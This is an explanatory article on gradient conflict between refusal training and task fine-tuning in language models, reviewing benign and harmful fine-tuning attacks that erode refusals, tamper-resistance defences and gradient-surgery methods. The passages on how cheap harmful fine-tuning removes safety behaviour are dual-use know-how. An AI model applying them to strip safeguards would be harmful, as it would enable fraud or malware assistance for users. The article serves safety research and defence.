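# Measuring conflict between safety gradients and task gradients in language models

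## Safety and task objectives in fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text. Then they train it on examples and human preferences that teach it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or malware. Anyone with suitable access can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples so that it gets better at a task such as answering legal questions or handling a company's support tickets. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the refusals. Researchers who study gradient conflict ask whether the changes that teach a new task work against the changes that taught the model to refuse, and what is lost by protecting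 the refusals.

The subject goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on harmless public datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. The effect of harmless data is more puzzling because the data contains no instruction to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that there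 may be a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

The effect also appears in models newer than those two. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. But the effect is not universal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models and contrasts harmless fine-tunes that weaken refusal with others that do not. Most of the evidence on conflict between safety and task objectives comes from open models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the largest commercial systems.

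### Losses, gradients and steps

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. For a language model, the usual loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target answer. The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. To lower the loss, training moves the weights the opposite way. Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small positive number, the learning rate. One fine-tuning step is then

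θ_new = θ − ηg

A gradient descent step on one loss also changes a second loss that isn't being trained on. The change is roughly −η times the inner product of the two losses' gradients, where η is the learning rate and the inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the inner product is positive, both losses fall. If it is zero, the second loss stays about the same, and if it is negative, the second loss rises, which is called gradient conflict. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses the same approximation to predict which harmless training examples will make a model more willing to give harmful answers.

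A model with only two weights can illustrate conflict between a task gradient and a safety gradient. Let the gradient of the new task's loss be (3, 4) and the gradient of the loss for refusing harmful requests be (−5, 0). Their inner product is 3 × (−5) + 4 × 0 = −15. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the task lowers the task loss by about 0.25 and raises the refusal loss by about 0.15. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is −15/25 = −0.6. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The conflict in this example comes entirely from the first weight. Applying only the second weight's part of the step would still lower the task loss by about 0.16 and would leave the refusal loss unchanged. Projection methods are meant to produce steps like this in full-sized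 models.

The cosine ignores size, so one task step can raise the safety loss more when the two gradients are long and at a slightly obtuse angle than when they are short and point in opposite directions. He and colleagues found that raw inner products favoured short training examples, so they rescaled the gradients before comparing them. The arithmetic also holds only for a small step of plain gradient descent. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. A fine-tuning run also takes many steps, over which the gradients change.

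The inner product of the two gradients is the same in either order. So if a step on the task raises the refusal loss, a step on refusals from the same starting point, with the same learning rate, raises the task loss by about the same amount. Conflict would therefore be relevant both to the refusals a model loses in fine-tuning and to the abilities it loses in safety training.

### Four gradients and their signs

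Four gradients recur in this literature. They differ in the requests and the answers on which researchers compute the loss.

| Gradient | Requests | Answers that lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient | Harmful | Safe answers, usually refusals |
| Harmful gradient | Harmful | Answers that comply |
| Task gradient | From the benign task that the model is learning | Correct answers for that task |
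| Capability gradient | From general abilities that the model already has | Correct answers that it should keep giving |

The safety, task and harmful gradients are each the gradient of a loss, and training lowers a loss by stepping against its gradient. A negative inner product between the safety gradient and the task gradient is therefore a problem, because learning the task makes refusals less likely. When the task gradient has a negative inner product with the harmful gradient, this can be a defence, because training the model to comply with harmful requests then also damages its useful abilities. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) creates this opposition on purpose. Its method, SEAM, adds to the training loss the cosine between the gradient on harmful answers and the gradient on ordinary instruction data. Training lowers this cosine, which pushes the two gradients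 towards opposite directions.

The names researchers give their gradients can be misleading. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use "harmful gradients" for gradients computed on harmful requests paired with refusals, which are safety gradients by the definitions in the table. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare the safety gradient with a "user task" gradient computed on customer data that may include harmful examples. If the data does include them, the "user task" gradient combines the task gradient with the harmful gradient, and a negative cosine may come from the harmful part alone.

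Flipping the sign of the safety gradient does not generally give the harmful gradient. It would if a model could give only two answers to a request, one refusal and one compliant reply, because their probabilities would add up to one and raising either would lower the other. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, so training on one refusal can take probability from other refusals, or from nonsense, and leave the compliant reply about as likely as before. The refusal and the compliant reply are also both fluent replies to the same question, so some changes to the weights lower both losses at once.

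An experiment by He and colleagues supports this, at least for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed an average harmful gradient from ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and an average safety gradient from the same requests with safe answers. They then ranked the Alpaca examples in two ways, first by inner product with the harmful gradient, and then by that inner product minus the one with the safety gradient. The two rankings would have been the same if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, but they differed. With the harmful gradient alone, fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6%, and on the 100 bottom-ranked examples 53.1%, so the ranking failed to identify the examples that most weakened safety. With both gradients, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%. Results varied considerably between training runs (the standard deviation for the 46.6%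 figure was 17 points), but noise is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

How similar a training example's gradient is to the safety gradient depends on the request as well as the answer. Chen and colleagues studied harmless requests that sound risky, also in a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Pairing these requests with refusals gave gradients closer to the safety gradient than pairing them with helpful answers did. But even with helpful answers, their gradients were more similar to the safety gradient than those from plainly harmless requests.

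### Who controls the training

In one common setting, a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and then runs the finished model itself, so it controls every step. Yi and colleagues assume that the company also keeps a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers. At each training step, it can compute a safety gradient from that set, compare it with the gradient from the customer's data and alter the update before applying it. This is called gradient surgery. A cruder method is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate of worst-scoring replies from 31.8% to 22.1%, still about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

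Once a developer releases a model's weights, whoever downloads them chooses the data, loss and learning rate for fine-tuning, and can leave out any protective step. A well-meaning user may run gradient surgery, but an attacker will not. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models, conclude that only defences that developers build in before release remain relevant in this setting. SEAM is one such defence. Because the developer cannot edit an attacker's updates, SEAM shapes the gradients that the attacker will encounter.

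The market for fine-tuning services is changing, and some services no longer fit either description. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers write their own loss and training loop, while the company's machines compute the gradients and update the weights. The company could technically alter an update, but the customer decides what the model learns.

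### What protection can cost

Tamper resistance is a model's ability to stay safe when someone who has its weights fine-tunes it for harm. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it may agree to any harmful request but be of little use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore look for the most harmful version of a model that has lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) call resistance strong if harmfulness never passes a threshold set by the defender, however long the attacker trains, and weak if it eventually does, but only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

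Safety training meant to defend a model can make it much less capable, even before anyone attacks it. This loss of capability is called the alignment tax. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that its developers had hardened with TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. The hardened model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Eight percentage points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

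Benign trainability is how well a protected model can still learn legitimate tasks. It is separate from current performance, since a model might keep its test scores yet resist all further training, harmful or benign. The idea that a model should block harmful adaptation while staying useful for wanted tasks goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). Rosati and colleagues specify that, on a harmless dataset, the protected model should reach about the same performance as the unprotected one in about the same number of steps. They treat this condition as optional because a model that fails it is still safe from attack, but they warn that without it people would have legitimate reasons to remove the defence. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) lists both benign utility and trainability among the properties a defence should preserve.

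When models are judged on several goals, no single score determines which is best. Suppose model A gets 90% on a task and answers 5% of harmful requests, model B gets 93% and answers 20%, and model C gets 88% and answers 10%. C is worse than A on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. The choice between A and B depends on how much one cares about each goal. If these are the only models available, A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can be improved without worsening another. Replacing either B or C with A improves safety, but replacing B lowers accuracy by three points, while replacing C raises it by two. Anyone who reports that a method improves safety should also say whether it reduces task performance, which requires measuring both.

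Researchers have studied two questions. The first is whether a training step that teaches a harmless task points against the safety gradient, and whether this conflict is why refusals weaken. Many researchers have assumed so, but Guo and colleagues reject conflict as the main cause. The second is how much protecting safety during fine-tuning reduces the model's existing abilities and its capacity to learn new ones.

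## What the angle between two gradients can show

Most of the theory of gradient conflict comes from multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. The mathematics is the same whatever the losses measure, so it also applies when one loss measures performance on a benign task and the other measures refusals. The two gradients at one setting of the weights are enough to predict how a single small step will change each loss. The angle between them doesn't show whether the model could end up good at both.

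### Why a step down one loss can raise another

A smooth loss is close to a straight slope if the weights don't move far. The first-order Taylor expansion makes this precise. Suppose training changes the weights from θ to θ − ηd, where d is some direction and η is the learning rate. A loss L with gradient g then becomes

L(θ − ηd) = L(θ) − η⟨g, d⟩ + terms of order η²

where ⟨g, d⟩ is the inner product. Making η ten times smaller makes the middle term ten times smaller and the remaining terms about a hundred times smaller. For a small enough step, the middle term therefore decides whether the loss rises or falls, unless it is zero.

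Now let the step be gradient descent on a loss L₁, so that d = g₁. L₁ changes by about −η|g₁|², where |g₁| is the length of the gradient, and this is always a fall. A second loss L₂ changes by about −η⟨g₂, g₁⟩, so it rises if the gradients conflict. Dividing the two changes gives the price of progress: for each unit by which the step lowers L₁, it raises L₂ by about

−cos φ × |g₂| / |g₁|

where φ is the angle between the gradients. A cosine of −0.05 looks harmless, but if g₂ is 20 times as long as g₁, then L₂ rises as fast as L₁ falls. If g₁ is the longer one by the same factor, L₂ rises by only 0.0025 for each unit of progress.

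A model that has just finished safety training may be close to a minimum of its safety loss, where the safety gradient is almost zero. The middle term is then also close to zero, and any harm from a task step comes mostly from the η² terms, which depend on the curvature of that loss.

### When no step improves both losses

Two gradients can conflict even though some other direction would lower both losses. One such direction is opposite to the sum of the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. The sum's inner product with each scaled gradient is 1 + cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients, and this is positive unless the cosine is exactly −1. So if the true cosine between a safety gradient and a task gradient is −0.5, some small step would lower both losses. The conflict only means that a small step to lower the task loss, using the task gradient alone, would raise the safety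 loss.

Shared improvement runs out at what mathematicians call a Pareto-stationary point. Weights θ are Pareto stationary for two losses if there are non-negative numbers w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, for which

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0

A point is Pareto stationary when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when either is zero, because no direction then lowers both losses to first order. Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but that the converse can fail. For example, both gradients are zero at a point where both losses have a local maximum, yet almost any move from there would lower both losses.

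### Four ways to combine two gradients

The oldest approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, with weights chosen in advance. Any minimum of such a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), trying every choice of weights, including zero, can reach the whole Pareto front. Neural network losses are not convex, so that guarantee doesn't apply to them.

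For example, the gradients g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (0, 2) conflict, since their inner product is −2 and their cosine is about −0.32. Their equally weighted sum is (3, 1), which has inner products of 8 with g₁ and 2 with g₂. A step along the sum therefore lowers both losses, although a step along either gradient alone would raise the other loss.

Sener and Koltun used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012. At each step it considers every weighted average of the gradients and chooses the shortest. If the shortest average has length zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, as Désidéri proved, the average is a direction that lowers every loss. For two gradients there is a formula for the weight on g₁:

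w₁ = ⟨g₂ − g₁, g₂⟩ / |g₁ − g₂|², cut off at 0 and 1

In the example, the weight on (3, −1) is 6/18, or one third, and the weighted average is ⅓(3, −1) + ⅔(0, 2) = (1, 1). Its inner product with each gradient is 2, so both losses fall at the same rate. The algorithm takes small steps when one gradient is very short, because the shortest average is then very short too. At an exact minimum of the safety loss, it would not update the model at all, even if the task loss were still high.

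PCGrad, the method that made "gradient surgery" a common term, comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It leaves gradients alone if their inner product is zero or positive. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other, by projection:

g₁′ = g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / |g₂|²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. In the example, g₁′ is (3, −1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 0) and g₂′ is (0, 2) + ⅕(3, −1) = (0.6, 1.8). PCGrad adds them to get (3.6, 1.8). With more than two tasks, it goes through the other tasks in random order and projects wherever it finds a conflict.

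Both methods can stop anywhere on the Pareto front, depending on where training begins. To avoid this, Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed CAGrad in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). CAGrad starts from the average gradient g₀ and, among all directions within a distance c|g₀| of it, picks the one that maximizes the smallest improvement in any loss. The user sets c. If c is 0, this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows it approaches multiple-gradient descent. For c below 1, Liu and colleagues proved that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss.

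The methods are easiest to compare when every step has the same length:

| Method | Direction | Fall in L₁ per unit of distance | Fall in L₂ per unit of distance | Weight on g₂ for each unit on g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 2.53 | 0.63 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (3.6, 1.8) | 2.24 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (1.5, 1.29) | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

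Every direction in the table is a weighted sum of the original gradients. For example, PCGrad's (3.6, 1.8) is 1.2g₁ + 1.5g₂, so surgery in this example amounts to putting more weight on the loss with the shorter gradient. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that PCGrad is always equivalent to reweighting the losses at each step. The weights change from step to step, and with more than two tasks they are partly random.

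### Conflict without a trade-off, and a trade-off without conflict

Two small examples show why the angle at one point doesn't settle whether two goals are compatible. Each has two weights, written x.

Let the losses be ½(u·x)² and ½(v·x)², with u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.5, 0.866). At x = (1, 1) the gradients are (1, 0) and about (−0.18, 0.32), and their cosine is −0.5. They conflict at this point, since a step on the first loss with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.405 but raises the second from 0.067 to 0.087. (The first-order Taylor approximation predicts a rise of 0.018, and the actual rise is just under 0.020.) Even a small step on the sum of the losses raises the second one. But both losses are zero at the origin, and gradient descent on their sum converges there if the learning rate is small enough. The second loss rises at first and then falls to zero, so there is no trade-off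 between minimizing one loss and minimizing the other.

Suppose the losses are ½|x − a|² and ½|x − b|², with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). At the origin the gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are at right angles and so do not conflict. Yet no point minimises both losses, because one is zero only at a and the other only at b. The Pareto-optimal points are those on the line segment between a and b. Gradient descent on the sum moves from the origin towards (0.5, 0.5). The cosine is 0 at the start, so measuring it only there would miss the trade-off. It falls to −0.6 halfway and to −1 at (0.5, 0.5), where each loss is 0.25 and neither can fall further without raising the other.

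The examples also show what happens when training minimises only one loss, as fine-tuning on task data alone does. In the first example, minimising only the first loss leads from (1, 1) to (0, 1), where the second loss is 0.375, more than five times its starting value, even though a perfect solution for both losses was available. In the second example, it leads from the origin to a, and the second loss doubles from 0.5 to 1, but a tenth of the way along, the second loss has reached only 0.505. Gradients at right angles at the start of fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

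### Measuring an angle across billions of weights

These examples have two weights and exact gradients. In a language model, the first problem is deciding which cosines count as small. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d. For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, so a cosine of −0.02 is more than a thousand times larger in size than the typical deviation, though it may still have little effect on the loss. Random directions are also an unrealistic comparison, because real gradients tend to concentrate in fewer directions and any two sets of fluent English answers have a lot in common. The gradients of unrelated tasks can therefore have cosines far above 1/√d.

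A better comparison is with gradients from similar data. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for image models, computing cosines between two tasks on the same image and between two images for the same task. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the cosines between tasks stayed within the range of the cosines between images. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, the pattern was mostly the reverse. The paper found no consistent evidence that conflict in direction is specific to learning several tasks. In every setting, however, gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images. Similarly, a negative cosine between the gradients for refusals and for a coding task would be stronger evidence that the two objectives conflict if two batches of coding examples rarely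 produced one.

Noise also pulls the measured cosine toward zero. Training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the result is the true gradient plus a random error. If the errors in two gradients are independent, and the squared length of each error is r times that of its true gradient, the measured cosine is on average roughly the true cosine divided by 1 + r. With r = 9, a true cosine of −0.6 comes out at about −0.06. Larger batches reduce r. Averaging inner products rather than cosines over many independent batches also helps. Independent errors cancel in the averaged inner product, but they make the measured gradients longer, which shrinks the cosine.

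Averages over a training run can mislead in another way. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) describes fine-tuning a video generator with an extra loss for tracking points between frames. Over the last 100 steps of three runs, the mean cosine between the gradients of the extra loss and the main loss was between −0.004 and 0.002, but the two conflicted (had a negative cosine) on 41%, 58% and 53% of steps. The paper interprets this as frequent conflict and frequent agreement that cancel out in the mean. That could be right, but if the gradients were at right angles, noise alone would make the measured cosine negative about half the time. Measuring the cosine on many batches at the same weights would help distinguish the two explanations, since a real conflict should stay negative from batch to batch.

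Papers also define conflict differently. *PiKE* (2025), on mixing data for large language models, reports that conflict is rare in large-scale training and that task gradients are mostly aligned or nearly at right angles. But it counts a conflict only when a task's gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of the overall loss, which includes that task. The gradients (3, −1) and (0, 2) have a negative inner product with each other, but they don't conflict by this definition because each has a positive inner product with their sum. Including a task's own gradient in the sum makes conflict harder to find, because a gradient's inner product with itself is positive. The *PiKE* result is evidence that mixed training rarely harms any task in the mix. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on a task alone, when the safety gradient isn't part of the sum.

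The cosine leaves out gradient lengths, which are also hard to interpret because they depend on the data as well as on the behaviour of interest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, notes that a gradient's size reflects how surprising the data are to the model and how long the target answers are. A safety gradient from short, predictable refusals may therefore be much smaller than one from long refusals with unusual wording, even if both kinds of refusal are equally safe.

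### What Adam does to the direction

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. Leaving aside small corrections, it changes the weights by −ηm/√v, dividing separately for each weight. The first-order change in a loss with gradient g is therefore −η⟨g, m/√v⟩, and the angle between the two raw gradients no longer determines its sign.

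The effect is clearest at the first step, where m/√v is the sign of each entry of the gradient. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −2). Their inner product is 1, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the task would slightly lower the safety loss. Adam's first step instead subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), which raises the safety loss because the inner product of (1, 1) with the safety gradient is −1. If the safety gradient is (−1, 2), the raw gradients conflict, but Adam's first step lowers the safety loss. Adam can also erase the differences between methods. Every direction in the table of four methods has two positive entries, so Adam's first step is the same whichever one it receives as the gradient.

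Three papers from 2026 study this problem in methods that remove conflict. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) separates two causes. The running average m may still contain old gradients that conflict with the current ones, and the division by √v can turn a safe direction into a harmful one even when no past gradients are kept. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measures how often this happens in networks that learn to solve physics equations. It takes the output of a surgery method that never conflicts with any loss, passes it to various optimisers and checks the resulting steps. In the worst case, 86.3% of the steps conflicted with at least one loss. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam can reverse the predicted effect on a loss and that, because v averages over past steps, it also blurs deliberate changes to the loss weights.

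These networks are very different from chat models, and 86.3% is the highest figure among many settings, but the algebra applies to any model trained with Adam. Researchers who want to know whether a training step harms safety should take the inner product of the safety gradient with the actual change in the weights, or measure the safety loss before and after the step.

### Weighted sums against gradient surgery

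If conflict between gradients is a major obstacle to learning several things at once, removing it should produce better models, and Yu and colleagues reported that it did. On a benchmark of ten simulated robot tasks, PCGrad learned all ten, while a standard method learned fewer than half. They wrote that conflict is "not detrimental on [its] own". They hypothesized that it does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step that follows the longer gradient then helps one task less than expected and hurts the other more.

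Two studies from 2022 found that much simpler training does as well as the special methods. Kurin and colleagues minimised the unweighted sum of the losses and added standard precautions against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large weights. They compared this with PCGrad, multiple-gradient descent and several other methods on three image datasets and on the same family of robot tasks. None of the special methods consistently did better. The robot result contradicts the one from Yu and colleagues. Kurin and colleagues believe that the baseline in that earlier work was weak because it did not put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. The special methods were also slower. On CelebA's 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the unweighted sum.

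The other study, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), is closer to language models. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters to translate English into both French and Chinese, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete. To trace the trade-off curve for ordinary weighted sums, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine language mixtures and six learning rates. PCGrad, multiple-gradient descent and the other special methods all landed on that curve. During most runs, the weights that these methods effectively gave to each language hardly changed.

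Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came partly from poorly tuned baselines. Published error rates for PCGrad on CelebA range from 8.69% to 10.01%. The difference they found between methods was much smaller, with 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.23% for a weighted sum. In their translation experiments, a coarse choice of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore seem better than an old one, even with proper error bars, only because someone tuned it more carefully.

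Xin and colleagues explain their results by arguing that special methods reach points that some weighted sum would also reach. Kurin and colleagues instead suggest that the special methods work by preventing overfitting, since they can stop at more points than training on the plain sum can. With two tasks, for example, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed, even if the sum could still fall. Kurin and colleagues call this explanation partial and don't rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

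The main theoretical reply came from Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They proved that in linear networks with too little capacity to fit every task, weighted sums generally can't reach the whole Pareto front, whatever the weights. They also trained a tiny network to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm. Across 100,000 random choices of weights, the solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two joints and worse on the rest, while multiple-gradient descent found a balanced solution. These results refute any claim that weighted sums are always enough, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't overturn the experiments of Xin and colleagues. The proofs also cover only linear networks at two extremes of limited capacity.

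The same analysis also implies that if a network is wide enough to fit every task at once, the Pareto front on the training data shrinks to a single point, which any positive task weights can reach. A model with billions of parameters may well be able to fit both a few thousand refusals and a few thousand task answers. There would then be no trade-off on the training examples, though there could still be one on new requests. The reverse happened when Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far less data. The training losses showed a clear trade-off, but on test data one mixture was best for both languages.

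The work on Adam suggests that surgery may have shown no advantage in these experiments partly because the optimiser changed the direction of its updates afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that correcting for Adam improved, on average, every type of special method they tried. Elich and colleagues had already shown that the optimiser can change which method performs best. In one of their image models, CAGrad came first with gradient descent plus momentum, and a simple method for weighting losses came first with Adam. But Adam can't be the whole explanation, because Xin and colleagues used it for translation and gradient descent with momentum for CelebA, and surgery had no advantage in either. Momentum can bring back some conflict, but it doesn't rescale the update to each parameter separately as Adam does. Improving surgery also doesn't show that it beats a weighted sum with tuned weights.

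Surgery still has one practical attraction, since searching for good weights takes a lot of compute. Xin and colleagues say their own search would take too much for routine use. A method that finds a reasonable balance in a single run could be worth having even if a long search would match it. For safety, surgery should be compared with a well-tuned mixture of task data and refusals. Fine-tuning on the task alone is much easier to beat because it gives refusals a weight of zero.

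## Measured angles between safety and task gradients

Several groups have measured the cosine between safety and task gradients in language models. They agree that gradients from harmful training data conflict with safety gradients, but they disagree about harmless data. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict with harmless data, while two papers from 2026 report that it is common. The disagreement matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and gradient conflict is one proposed explanation.

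### Cosines as the share of harmful data rises

Yi and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in a customer's data and compared the gradient from that data with the safety gradient. The first two columns below come from their work.

| Harmful share of the data | Measured cosine | Angle | Cosine predicted by simple mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 89° | (used for the prediction) |
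| 25% | −0.05 | 93° | −0.03 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 95° | −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 97° | −0.15 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 99° | (used for the prediction) |

The prediction treats the customer's gradient as a weighted average of two fixed, perpendicular gradients of equal length, one from harmless data and one from harmful data. It uses only the first and last measurements but comes within 0.02 of the other three. The harmful examples alone can therefore account for the trend.

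When all the data is harmful, the customer's gradient is a harmful gradient. Its cosine with the safety gradient is −0.16, so the two are much closer to perpendicular than to opposite. This fits the earlier finding by He and colleagues that the harmful gradient is not the safety gradient with its sign flipped.

In the paper's default setup, Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google chat model with about 4 billion parameters, on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used 1,000 examples in batches of 10. They trained with rank-8 LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

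Yi and colleagues don't say which safety loss produced the cosines, when in training they measured them, or whether each is an average over many batches. They describe two safety losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, computed on target refusals. The other, SafeGrad's default, is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmful requests have moved from the original model's. The cosines appear before the paper introduces the KL loss, so they probably come from cross-entropy.

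The cosines also don't track the damage to safety very closely. With 5% harmful data, interpolating between the first two rows gives a cosine just above zero, yet after ordinary fine-tuning on such a mixture, the model gave unsafe replies to 34.9% of harmful prompts. With 25% harmful data, the cosine was −0.05 and the model gave unsafe replies to 53.8% of harmful prompts. An average cosine may hide the steps that damage safety, since with 5% harmful data only about 40% of batches of 10 would contain any harmful example.

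### Reports of conflict on harmless tasks

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tracked the cosine between the safety and task gradients while fine-tuning a Llama model on SST2, with no harmful examples in the task data. The cosine was negative in "a large fraction" of steps, but they give no percentage. Their method trains a model to keep refusing when someone disables the neurons most closely tied to refusal. Its safety loss has three parts: the loss on refusals, the same loss with those neurons disabled, and a KL divergence between the model's outputs with the neurons active and with them disabled.

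| | Yi and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-3-4B-IT by default | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Harmless data | SST2 by default | SST2 |
| Safety loss | Not stated | Three parts, two involving disabled neurons |
| Trained weights | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Training step | Not stated | Throughout fine-tuning |
| Result on harmless data | Cosine of 0.02 | Negative in "a large fraction" of steps |

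These results may be consistent with each other. If the cosines at individual steps had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third would be negative.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They report that safety gradients occupy a small subspace, that gradients for useful tasks spread over a much larger one, and that the two subspaces are "often negatively correlated". They say this causes conflict during fine-tuning, and their training method removes the conflicting part of each update. But a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so two subspaces can't be negatively correlated. Any negative correlation must be between particular gradients within them, and it affects safety only if training follows those gradients.

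Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of individual examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They say that gradients from plainly harmless requests have low similarity to safety gradients, which suggests that the two are nearly perpendicular rather than opposed.

### Why one refusal can stand in for many

The gradient for one weight matrix is also a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into a sum of pieces, each linking one direction in the layer's input space to one direction in its output space. The singular value of a piece is its size. A gradient is approximately low-rank if a few pieces account for most of its squared length.

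*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the squared length of the gradient on a refusal comes from its 20 largest singular values. The share was 86% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of these models has thousands of possible directions per layer.

Some of this concentration is unavoidable. Each token (a word or part of a word) contributes at most one piece, so the gradient on a 50-token text can't contain more than 50 pieces, whatever the text is about. Text length can't fully explain the concentration, because the 100 largest singular values covered only 95% to 98% of the gradients' squared length, which means the gradients must have involved more than 100 tokens. Testing whether the concentration is specific to safety would require a comparison with harmless answers of the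 same length, but the published figures cover only safety gradients.

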